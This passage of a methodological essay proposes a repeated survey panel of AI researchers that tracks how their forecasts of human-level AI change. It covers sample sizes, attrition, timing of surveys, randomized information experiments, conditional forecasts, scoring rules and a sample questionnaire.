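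The dates forecast in the oldest ESPAI wave are also starting to arrive. In 2016, researchers expected AI to outdo people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, and language models could arguably do both by 2023. But these dates were medians, so about half of the milestones should arrive early even if the forecasts were well calibrated. Truck driving, which the researchers expected by 2027, will be a useful test of whether milestones also arrive late. It will be hard to score, because ESPAI asks when a task becomes feasible, and people can disagree for years about whether AI could do a job that companies haven't given it.

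### LEAP's early results

One of LEAP's forecasts is nearly due. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8. The forecast is for the longest horizon reached, so the final figure can't be lower than that. The public's median forecast of 3 hours was too low within days. The experts' forecast will be about right only if the best model at the end of December improves on May's by a tenth or less. If horizons doubled every five and a half months, the slower of the two rates Kokotajlo used in early 2026, the year-end figure would be about 8 hours.

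That matters for a longer forecast from the same wave. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Someone who expects a horizon of 3.4 hours in December 2026 and 8 hours in 2030 is forecasting a much slower rate of growth than the one in the spring. Members who revise the first figure should also reconsider the second, and asking both questions again would show whether they do.

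Another LEAP question was settled long before its 2040 deadline. The experts gave a 60% chance that by then AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day. OpenAI may have met the question's condition first. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also on the list, in September.

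The score for this forecast depends heavily on the deadline. A 60% chance by the end of 2040 of something that has happened gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable. But if a member had spread that 60% evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, only about 6% would fall before the end of 2026, and the Brier score for that deadline would be about 0.9. That member would have been fairly confident that AI would do this eventually but badly wrong about when, which is what a panel on AI timelines is meant to forecast. One early success still can't show that LEAP's experts are too cautious in general. To test that, the organisers need to score every milestone for the same deadline, including those that AI has yet to reach.

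### Does near-term accuracy earn trust in distant dates?

Economic panels give some support to the idea that the people who forecast AI benchmarks best in 2026 could also tell us when to expect HLMI. Rich and Tracy found that forecasters who were more accurate at one horizon or on one variable tended to be more accurate on others. But those horizons were close together, and skill can fade quickly as the horizon lengthens. In the study by Kenny and colleagues, every regular member had a lower average absolute error than three crude benchmark forecasts when predicting growth one year ahead, but only a few did when predicting it two years ahead.

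The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. The most accurate participants disagreed with one another about the long run roughly as much as everyone else did, so their record doesn't help in choosing between long-range views. Accurate forecasters may still be better at long-range questions, but nobody can check that yet.

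The AI Digest result has a similar explanation. Two people can agree about next year's benchmarks but differ by decades about HLMI, because one thinks high scores will soon lead to machines that can do real jobs and the other doesn't. Epoch AI gives the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. A panel can't settle this disagreement by asking more benchmark questions.

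Questions are useful here only if people with short and long timelines answer them differently. Suppose one side gives an event a 50% chance, the other says 40%, and the first side's probability is correct. It would typically take about 150 unrelated questions like this for the evidence to favour that side by 20 to 1. If the two sides say 80% and 20%, about four questions are enough. Before each wave, the organisers could try out candidate questions on a few members from each side and keep those on which the sides differ most. Questions about paid work, such as how much of a company's customer service AI handles without human help, may divide members more than questions about another mathematics test.

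A strong record on such questions would justify only limited trust in a member's long-range forecasts. Someone who correctly forecasts the effects of AI on employment through 2030 has probably understood something that matters for HLMI, but may still be wrong about an obstacle that appears later. A poor record is easier to use. If a member's 80% ranges contain the correct answer only half the time on one-year questions, the panel can reasonably widen that member's long-range distributions.

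### Scoring forecasters against each other

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each member for predicting the other group's median forecast. A member who expects the other group to work hard and answer accurately should do the same, because an accurate forecast is then the best prediction of that group's median. The organisers can pay everyone within days, even for a question about 2100.

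The weakness is that respondents are rewarded for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right. If everyone has read that ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2047 and expects others to repeat it, they can all answer 2047 and receive full marks. LEAP's questions about how the panel will vote are partly circular in the same way, but the panel votes years later, when members will have seen what happened.

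Reciprocal scoring also discourages members from using what only they know. In the earlier example of the AI test, everyone starts at 50, and one member has private evidence pointing to a score of 80, so their honest forecast is 65. This member expects other people's evidence to point to about 65 as well. But the others will also move only halfway from 50 to whatever their evidence suggests, so their median should be about 57.5, which becomes the best answer under reciprocal scoring. If the others reason in the same way, the best answer falls to 53.75, and repeating this reasoning would eventually bring everyone back to the 50 they started with.

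Real forecasters probably don't reason that far, and many may give their honest view. The choice of target group is still a problem, because it can determine the result when groups disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly moved either side. A member paid to predict the AI experts' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 should have answered about 3%, and one paid to predict the superforecasters' median should have answered about 0.4%.

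A panel can still learn from these predictions if it keeps them separate from members' own forecasts. It could ask each member for a personal probability of HLMI by 2040, with no prize attached, and then award a prize for the best prediction of the panel's median. Members whose two answers are far apart know that they hold an unusual view, so their written reasons are worth reading first. The organisers can save accuracy prizes for deadlines that will pass while the panel is still running.

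## A panel design worked through

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether AI researchers change their timelines over three years, and why. Its budget for paying respondents is about the same as that of LEAP, which would pay its 339 experts $678,000 a year if they all answered every survey. The organisation could afford to survey the same 880 researchers every quarter and 600 others once each year.

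All panel members should come from the recent authors at the six venues that ESPAI has used since 2023. Anyone can rebuild that list, the organisers can draw from it in the same way every year, and the results will be comparable with ESPAI's. But it leaves out economists, policy experts and company researchers who don't publish.

### How many people

To find out how many people a panel needs, start with the smallest average revision worth detecting, δ. If individual revisions have a standard deviation of σ_d, the number of matched respondents required is

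n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_d² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real revision of size δ. The spread of revisions depends on the spread of the answers themselves, σ, and on the correlation ρ between one person's answers in the two waves:

σ_d² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

This calculation works better with the logarithm of the number of years until HLMI than with the number itself. The 50% dates that Müller and Bostrom collected have a standard deviation of 153 years because a few respondents gave very distant dates. Taking the logarithm reduces the influence of those answers and treats a change from 10 years to 5 as equal to a change from 100 to 50.

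Zhang and colleagues used this scale when they compared the two versions of their question among 289 researchers. Their standard error of 0.195 implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the answers, if the two groups were equal in size. With that spread, if the typical answer is 40 years, about a third of respondents would give less than 7 years or more than 220.

The table assumes this spread and a correlation of 0.7, which is a guess to be replaced with an estimate from the first two waves. It shows the smallest average shortening of the wait that each design has an 80% chance of detecting, using a typical wait of 30 years as an example.

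| People in each wave | Same people both times | Two independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 41% (30 years to 18) | 62% (30 years to 11) |
| 264 | 20% (30 years to 24) | 34% (30 years to 20) |
| 1,000 | 11% (30 years to 27) | 19% (30 years to 24) |

Following the same people helps because lasting differences between them cancel out when waves are compared. If respondents' answers in two waves have a correlation of ρ, two independent samples need n/(1 − ρ) people each to match the precision of n matched respondents. With a correlation of 0.7, 264 matched respondents give the same precision as two separate samples of 880. The gain depends heavily on the correlation. The smallest shortening of timelines that the 264 people could detect would be 12% if the correlation were 0.9 and 25% if it were 0.5.

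The first number in the table, 49, is how many people Zhang and colleagues matched between 2016 and 2019. The group's typical predicted wait grew from about 46 years to about 56, or roughly 0.2 on the log scale. On these assumptions, a study of 49 people had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a change that small, and would have needed about 340 people for an 80% chance.

The organisers should therefore aim to have 340 permanent members left after three years. LEAP may have lost as many as a third of its experts and superforecasters in nine months. If this panel lost a third of its members in the first year and a tenth of those remaining in each of the next two years, it would need to start with about 640 members.

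Recruiting that many will be hard. Murphy and colleagues expanded their lists to about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. At the same 7% rate, the organisers would have to invite about 9,000 of the roughly 20,000 authors at the six venues. The panel's members would be less prominent than LEAP's, but there would be enough of them to detect modest changes of mind.

### Who stays and who joins

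The 640 permanent members supply the main series. They may come to differ from the rest of the field, so the panel also needs 240 rotating members, who each stay for two years. Thirty join and thirty leave each quarter.

The new members come from a fresh sample of 600 researchers, whom the organisers survey once a year. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, getting 600 responses takes 4,000 invitations. Reminders are worth sending, since AI Impacts' response rate in 2022 rose from 8–9% to about 17% after several reminders. The invitation should describe the topic vaguely, as AI Impacts does, so that people with strong views about AI risk are no more likely to reply than others.

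After the fresh sample has answered, the organisers invite everyone in it to join the rotating part. They pick 120 of those who accept and assign each a random starting quarter over the following year, so they can measure whether taking part changes people's answers. They can also use the fresh survey to check whether people who accept gave earlier dates than people who decline.

Each of the 240 rotating members is paid as much per survey as a permanent member, but the panel can track how their beliefs change for at most two years.

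Members can also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a research network on long-running surveys, sorts losses by whether organisers failed to locate people, contact them or persuade them to take part. Researchers who change jobs often lose their old email address, so the organisers should collect a second one at the start.

Since 2021, AmeriSpeak, a panel of US households, has asked members how likely they are to answer future surveys, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Kolenikov uses these answers and members' response records to predict who will drop out. A panel on AI timelines could ask the same question every quarter and telephone members who say they have become less likely to respond.

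Anyone who misses two quarterly surveys in a row gets a single exit question asking for the chance of HLMI by the end of 2040 and the reason for leaving. They should receive $25 for answering, which takes two minutes. AI Impacts gave people who declined its 2024 survey an unpaid way to say why, and only 12 out of tens of thousands seem to have done so.

| Part of the panel | People | Payment | Yearly cost |
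|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent members | 640 | $125 for each quarterly survey | $320,000 |
| Rotating members | 240 | $125 for each quarterly survey | $120,000 |
| Short surveys | All 880 | $20, four times a year | $70,400 |
| Fresh sample | 600 a year | $50 | $30,000 |
| Retests after two weeks | 100 a quarter | $20 | $8,000 |
| Exit questions | About 150 a year | $25 | $3,750 |
| Accuracy payments | All 880 | $50 on average | $44,000 |

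The total is about $596,000 a year, before staff costs. The accuracy payments should rise steadily with each member's score. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a different scheme, a $300 bonus for forecasters who complete twelve months and finish in the top half for accuracy. Such a bonus should help keep people in the panel but, like any contest, it can reward extreme forecasts.

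### When to ask

The main survey should be quarterly. When waves are further apart, careless answers distort tests of updating less, and the surveys take less of members' time. A LEAP expert who takes the median 44 minutes on each monthly survey spends almost nine hours a year. Four half-hour surveys and four five-minute ones would take less than two and a half hours.

A quarterly survey can't show which of the quarter's events changed people's minds. Surveying members just after each major model release leaves no comparison group, because companies often announce releases with little notice, so nobody will have been surveyed just before. Letting members choose when to answer doesn't solve the problem either, since people who answer early may differ from people who answer late.

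The organisers can instead give every member one short survey each quarter, in a week chosen at random from the eleven between main surveys. About 80 people then answer each week. When a company releases an important model, the organisers already have answers from the previous four weeks and can compare them with those from the next four. The short survey asks only for the chance of HLMI by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2040.

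Suppose members assigned to the four weeks before a release have raised their 2040 probability by an average of 0.5 points since the last main survey, while those assigned to the four weeks after have raised theirs by 3.5. The release, and anything else that happened around then, added about three points. With 250 answers on each side and a standard deviation of 12 points in individual changes, the margin of error on that difference is about two points.

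The comparison should use the week the organisers assigned, even for members who answered late. Otherwise people who wait for news before answering would all count as having answered after it. Each short survey should also close within a few days.

The drawbacks are that many short surveys will fall in uneventful weeks and that the effects of two releases within a month would be hard to tell apart. The response to a single release is also weak evidence of how researchers respond to releases in general, so the organisers should wait until they have covered perhaps ten before drawing conclusions.

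### Showing members a fact

Even a clean comparison before and after a release doesn't show what about the release mattered. Economists test this more directly by giving people a piece of information and measuring how much their beliefs change.

Olivier Armantier and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2016. They asked US consumers what inflation they expected, showed some of them either recent food price inflation or professional forecasters' predictions, and then asked again. People revised their expectations toward the information, and those who had been less certain revised them more. In 2022 Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber reported an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans and eight kinds of information. Reading the Federal Reserve's full policy statement had about the same average effect as being told its inflation target, while reading a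 news article about the policy meeting had about half that effect.

An AI panel could do the same with METR's time horizons. All members forecast the longest horizon at 80% success for the end of next year. A random half then see a chart of past horizons and the figure that the recent trend implies, say 16 hours. Everyone forecasts again. If people shown the chart give it a weight of w, then

second forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × 16 hours,

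with all the forecasts in logarithms, because horizons grow by doubling. Someone who moves from 4 hours to 8 has gone halfway to 16, so for that person w is 0.5.

The group that sees no chart must also answer twice, because second answers differ from first ones even without new information. In each group, the analyst fits a line predicting second forecasts from first forecasts, then compares the two slopes. If the slope is 0.9 without the chart and 0.54 with it, w is 1 − 0.54/0.9, or 0.4. With 300 people in each group, and a scatter around each line half as large as the spread of first forecasts, the margin of error on w is about 0.07.

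The organisers also ask for the chance of HLMI by 2040 before and after, to see whether the fact matters for timelines. Suppose that, among members who started below 16 hours, the chart raises the horizon forecast by 0.8 doublings and the chance of HLMI by 2 points, relative to similar members who didn't see it. Each extra doubling then corresponds to a rise of about 2.5 points in the chance of HLMI. If that chance hardly moves although w is large, members accept the trend but don't think it has much bearing on HLMI.

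A small w is harder to interpret, because many AI researchers will have known the figures already. The organisers should therefore ask members for the current longest horizon before showing anyone the chart. They should also repeat the HLMI question in the next wave, since some people may adjust their answer right after seeing the chart only because they think they are expected to.

These experiments change the panel they are meant to study. To limit this effect, they should come at the end of a main survey, no more than once or twice a year. A random 200 permanent members should never take part. If their timelines begin to differ from everyone else's, the experiments are affecting the main series.

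### Asking in advance what would change a timeline

Information experiments can only use facts that already exist. To learn how members might respond to future evidence, the organisers can describe a possible result and ask members what they would believe if it occurred.

METR tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot published in August 2025. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. A tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Participants then estimated the probability again, assuming each of several hypothetical results in tests of AI's ability to do AI research.

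The median expert gave the speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. Assuming results above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference, because many participants already expected such results by 2027. Conditional questions can therefore show which tests are worth building and who would change their mind.

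It also revealed a dispute that evidence about the speed of AI would not settle. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, a median chance of more than 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Written explanations suggest this was partly because experts generally took the threefold acceleration to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters were divided about that.

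These figures are only suggestive because there were just 18 participants. METR concludes that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but almost all of the convergence came from the superforecasters' median. One or two people can shift the median of such a small group by several points.

A larger panel should also ask how likely the result is. Take a member who gives the speed-up an 8% chance, or 18% if AI beats researchers at month-long projects, and who thinks that result has a 25% chance. Consistency then fixes the member's probability if the result doesn't occur:

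(0.08 − 0.25 × 0.18) / 0.75 = 0.047.

This member's forecast should rise by 10 points if AI succeeds and fall by about 3 if it doesn't. The survey can display the implied 4.7% and ask the member whether it looks right.

When the deadline passes, the organisers compare the predicted revisions with the actual ones. If the average member planned to raise their forecast by 10 points and raised it by 4, they may have responded less than they intended, or other news may have lowered their forecast. Comparing members with each other helps distinguish these explanations, because news that moves everyone equally cancels out. If members responded as they intended, those who planned to move by 20 points should have moved about 10 points more than those who planned to move by 10.

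The planned and actual revisions should be measured from different starting answers, because an error in a shared one would make them agree too closely. One of them should therefore start from the most recent short survey. Only a random half of members should be asked to state a plan, so that comparing them with the rest shows whether the question changes how they follow the news.

Conditional questions also show which panel members think benchmarks are a good guide to HLMI, since only those members would plan to shorten their timelines if scores rose faster than expected.

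### A sample questionnaire

The quarterly survey could have eight items. Before answering the first two, every panel member would read ESPAI's full definition of HLMI, with its instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

1. What is the probability that HLMI will be feasible by the end of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2100?
2. By what year will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI is feasible? You may answer "never".
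3. What is the probability that AGI, under LEAP's definition, will exist by the end of 2030, 2035 and 2040?
4. What will be the longest METR time horizon at 80% success at the end of next year? Give your 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.
5. What percentage of US work hours will generative AI assist at the end of next year? Give the same five percentiles.
6. How likely is it that, by the end of next year, an AI system will beat expert researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month? What would your probability of HLMI by 2040 be if this happened, and if it didn't?
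7. If your view of HLMI has changed since the last survey, what was the main reason? Choose from new evidence about AI, a new argument, a corrected mistake, a different assumption about regulation, or the passage of time, and explain in up to 100 words.
8. How likely are you to answer the next survey?

Half of the members always see item 2 before item 1. Item 3 is about AGI itself instead of a future panel vote, although the organisers may never be able to score the answers. Only half of the members see the last part of item 6. Members complete item 7 after giving their new answers, when the survey can show them their old ones.

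Item 7 matters because one revision can have several causes. When Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his timeline in early 2026, the AI Futures Project listed a new version of METR's data among the reasons. He had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An average date would not distinguish this change in judgement from the change in measurement.

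The organisers should test the question wording before the first wave. AI Impacts has test respondents think aloud as they answer, which shows how they interpret each question. This takes weeks, but a bad question wastes everyone's time. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about the use of AI in schools because so many panel members had misunderstood it.

### An analysis plan written in advance

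The organisers should publish their analysis plan before the first wave, because small choices can decide the result. In the matched group that Zhang and colleagues studied, a test found a significant change among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03), but not among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). A researcher could have picked either half afterwards and reported a clear shift or complete stability.

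Zhang and colleagues departed from their plan by adopting a new way to combine forecasts. They said so and also ran the planned method, which is the right way to handle such a change. They added that none of the significant predictors of timelines in their regressions would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The plan for this panel has one main outcome, the average revision in the probability of HLMI by the end of 2040 among people who answered both waves. With 340 people and a standard deviation of 12 points in individual revisions, it has an 80% chance of detecting an average revision of 1.8 points. The steps come in this order:

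1. Count the stayers, joiners and leavers, and calculate how much of the change in the overall average comes from turnover.
2. Report the stayers' average revision and its margin of error.
3. Calculate the revision that each member's earlier answers imply if nothing but time has passed, and subtract it.
4. Use the retests to estimate random error, then test whether members revise too little or too much.
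5. Compare permanent members, rotating members and the fresh sample in the same quarter.
6. Estimate the effect of each major release from the randomly assigned weeks.
7. Estimate the weight members give to new facts, and compare planned revisions with actual ones.
8. Measure disagreement and individual uncertainty separately among stayers.
9. Score every deadline that has passed, including those for events that haven't happened.

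Everything else is exploratory, and the organisers should label it that way. The first two steps take a day once the data are in, so the organisers can publish their results with every wave. The fourth needs at least a year of answers, and the ninth will provide little information about HLMI for a long time.

The plan should also state how to convert results into plain language. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years at set probabilities lowered the log of the wait by 0.57, which they describe as a 57% shorter wait. The wait was actually 43% shorter, because e to the power of −0.57 is about 0.57, which means the wait was 57% as long.

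### Comparison with LEAP and ESPAI

| Feature | Proposed panel | LEAP | ESPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 880 members, 600 fresh respondents a year | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | 2,778 respondents in 2023 |
| Population | Authors at six venues | Prominent experts in four fields, plus the other two groups | Authors at six venues since 2023 |
| Frequency | Quarterly, with a short survey in between | About monthly | 2016, then yearly from 2022 to 2024 |
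| Time per person | About 2⅓ hours a year | About 9 hours a year for experts | About a quarter of an hour |
| Payment | $580 a year, plus accuracy payments | $2,000 a year for experts, plus prizes | $50 |
| Repeated questions | HLMI every quarter | Selected questions, after about a year | Nearly all questions in every wave |
| Form of the HLMI or AGI question | Both versions, to everyone | Whether and when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | One of two versions, at random |
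| Date of response | Random week for short surveys | Any time while the wave is open | Any time while the survey is open |
| Evidence on why beliefs move | Facts shown at random, conditional forecasts, stated reasons | Written rationales for each forecast | Open-ended questions to some respondents |
| Range of topics | Narrow | Very wide | Wide |

LEAP does several things better than this design. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of rationales in three waves, and the questions cover science, jobs, security and many other topics. LEAP can also compare experts with superforecasters and the public. Its organisers plan to test different wordings and question orders, and have already tested the default answers in their forms. They could adopt much of this design by adding two HLMI questions to every third survey and randomising when members receive them.

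ESPAI reaches far more researchers at a much lower cost per person, and it remains the better way to learn what the whole field thinks in a given year.

### Trade-offs

Surveying less often keeps more members in the panel but gives fewer chances to observe them changing their minds. Over three years, the proposed quarterly panel gets at most 11 revisions per person from its main survey, compared with 35 for a monthly one. This tradeoff is reasonable for timelines, since much of what a monthly survey records is random error. It would be a bad tradeoff for a question about the next few months, because a quarterly panel might miss the change altogether.

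Other researchers can check the results only if they can follow each member's answers, but publishing those answers, even anonymously, may reveal who the members are. LEAP's experts include 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and a person's field, employer and country might be enough to identify one of them. The forecasts themselves can also identify someone, because a researcher who publicly moves from 2031 to 2033 and then to 2030 will probably be the only panel member with that record.

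The organisers can publish each member's forecasts under a permanent ID number after a three-month delay, with nothing about the person except whether they work in industry. The written reasons should appear separately, without the ID numbers. Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement could see the rest of the data. Outsiders could not then reweight the public data by region. Members who have already published their timelines would still be at some risk of being identified, so the organisers should warn them before they join.

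Keeping a question's wording fixed between rounds can leave it out of date. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which a reader pointed out was five problems out of 15. The organisers would have learned little from repeating the 2030 question a year later.

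Replacing a question breaks the series, however. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues changed the target dates for AI milestones from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to 1, 5 and 10. They had good reasons to want nearer dates, but could no longer compare the raw answers of people who had given probabilities in both surveys. They also asked each person about only a few milestones, so each milestone had fewer than ten matched pairs of answers.

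The panel should therefore keep the HLMI and AGI questions unchanged for as long as it runs and expect to replace the others. Near-term questions should ask about quantities with no ceiling, such as hours of work or dollars of revenue, because these stay useful longer than scores that stop at 100%. Even these measures can change while keeping the same name, as METR's time horizons did when METR issued version 1.1 in January 2026. Each question should name the version it refers to, and any question being replaced should run alongside its replacement for at least two waves.
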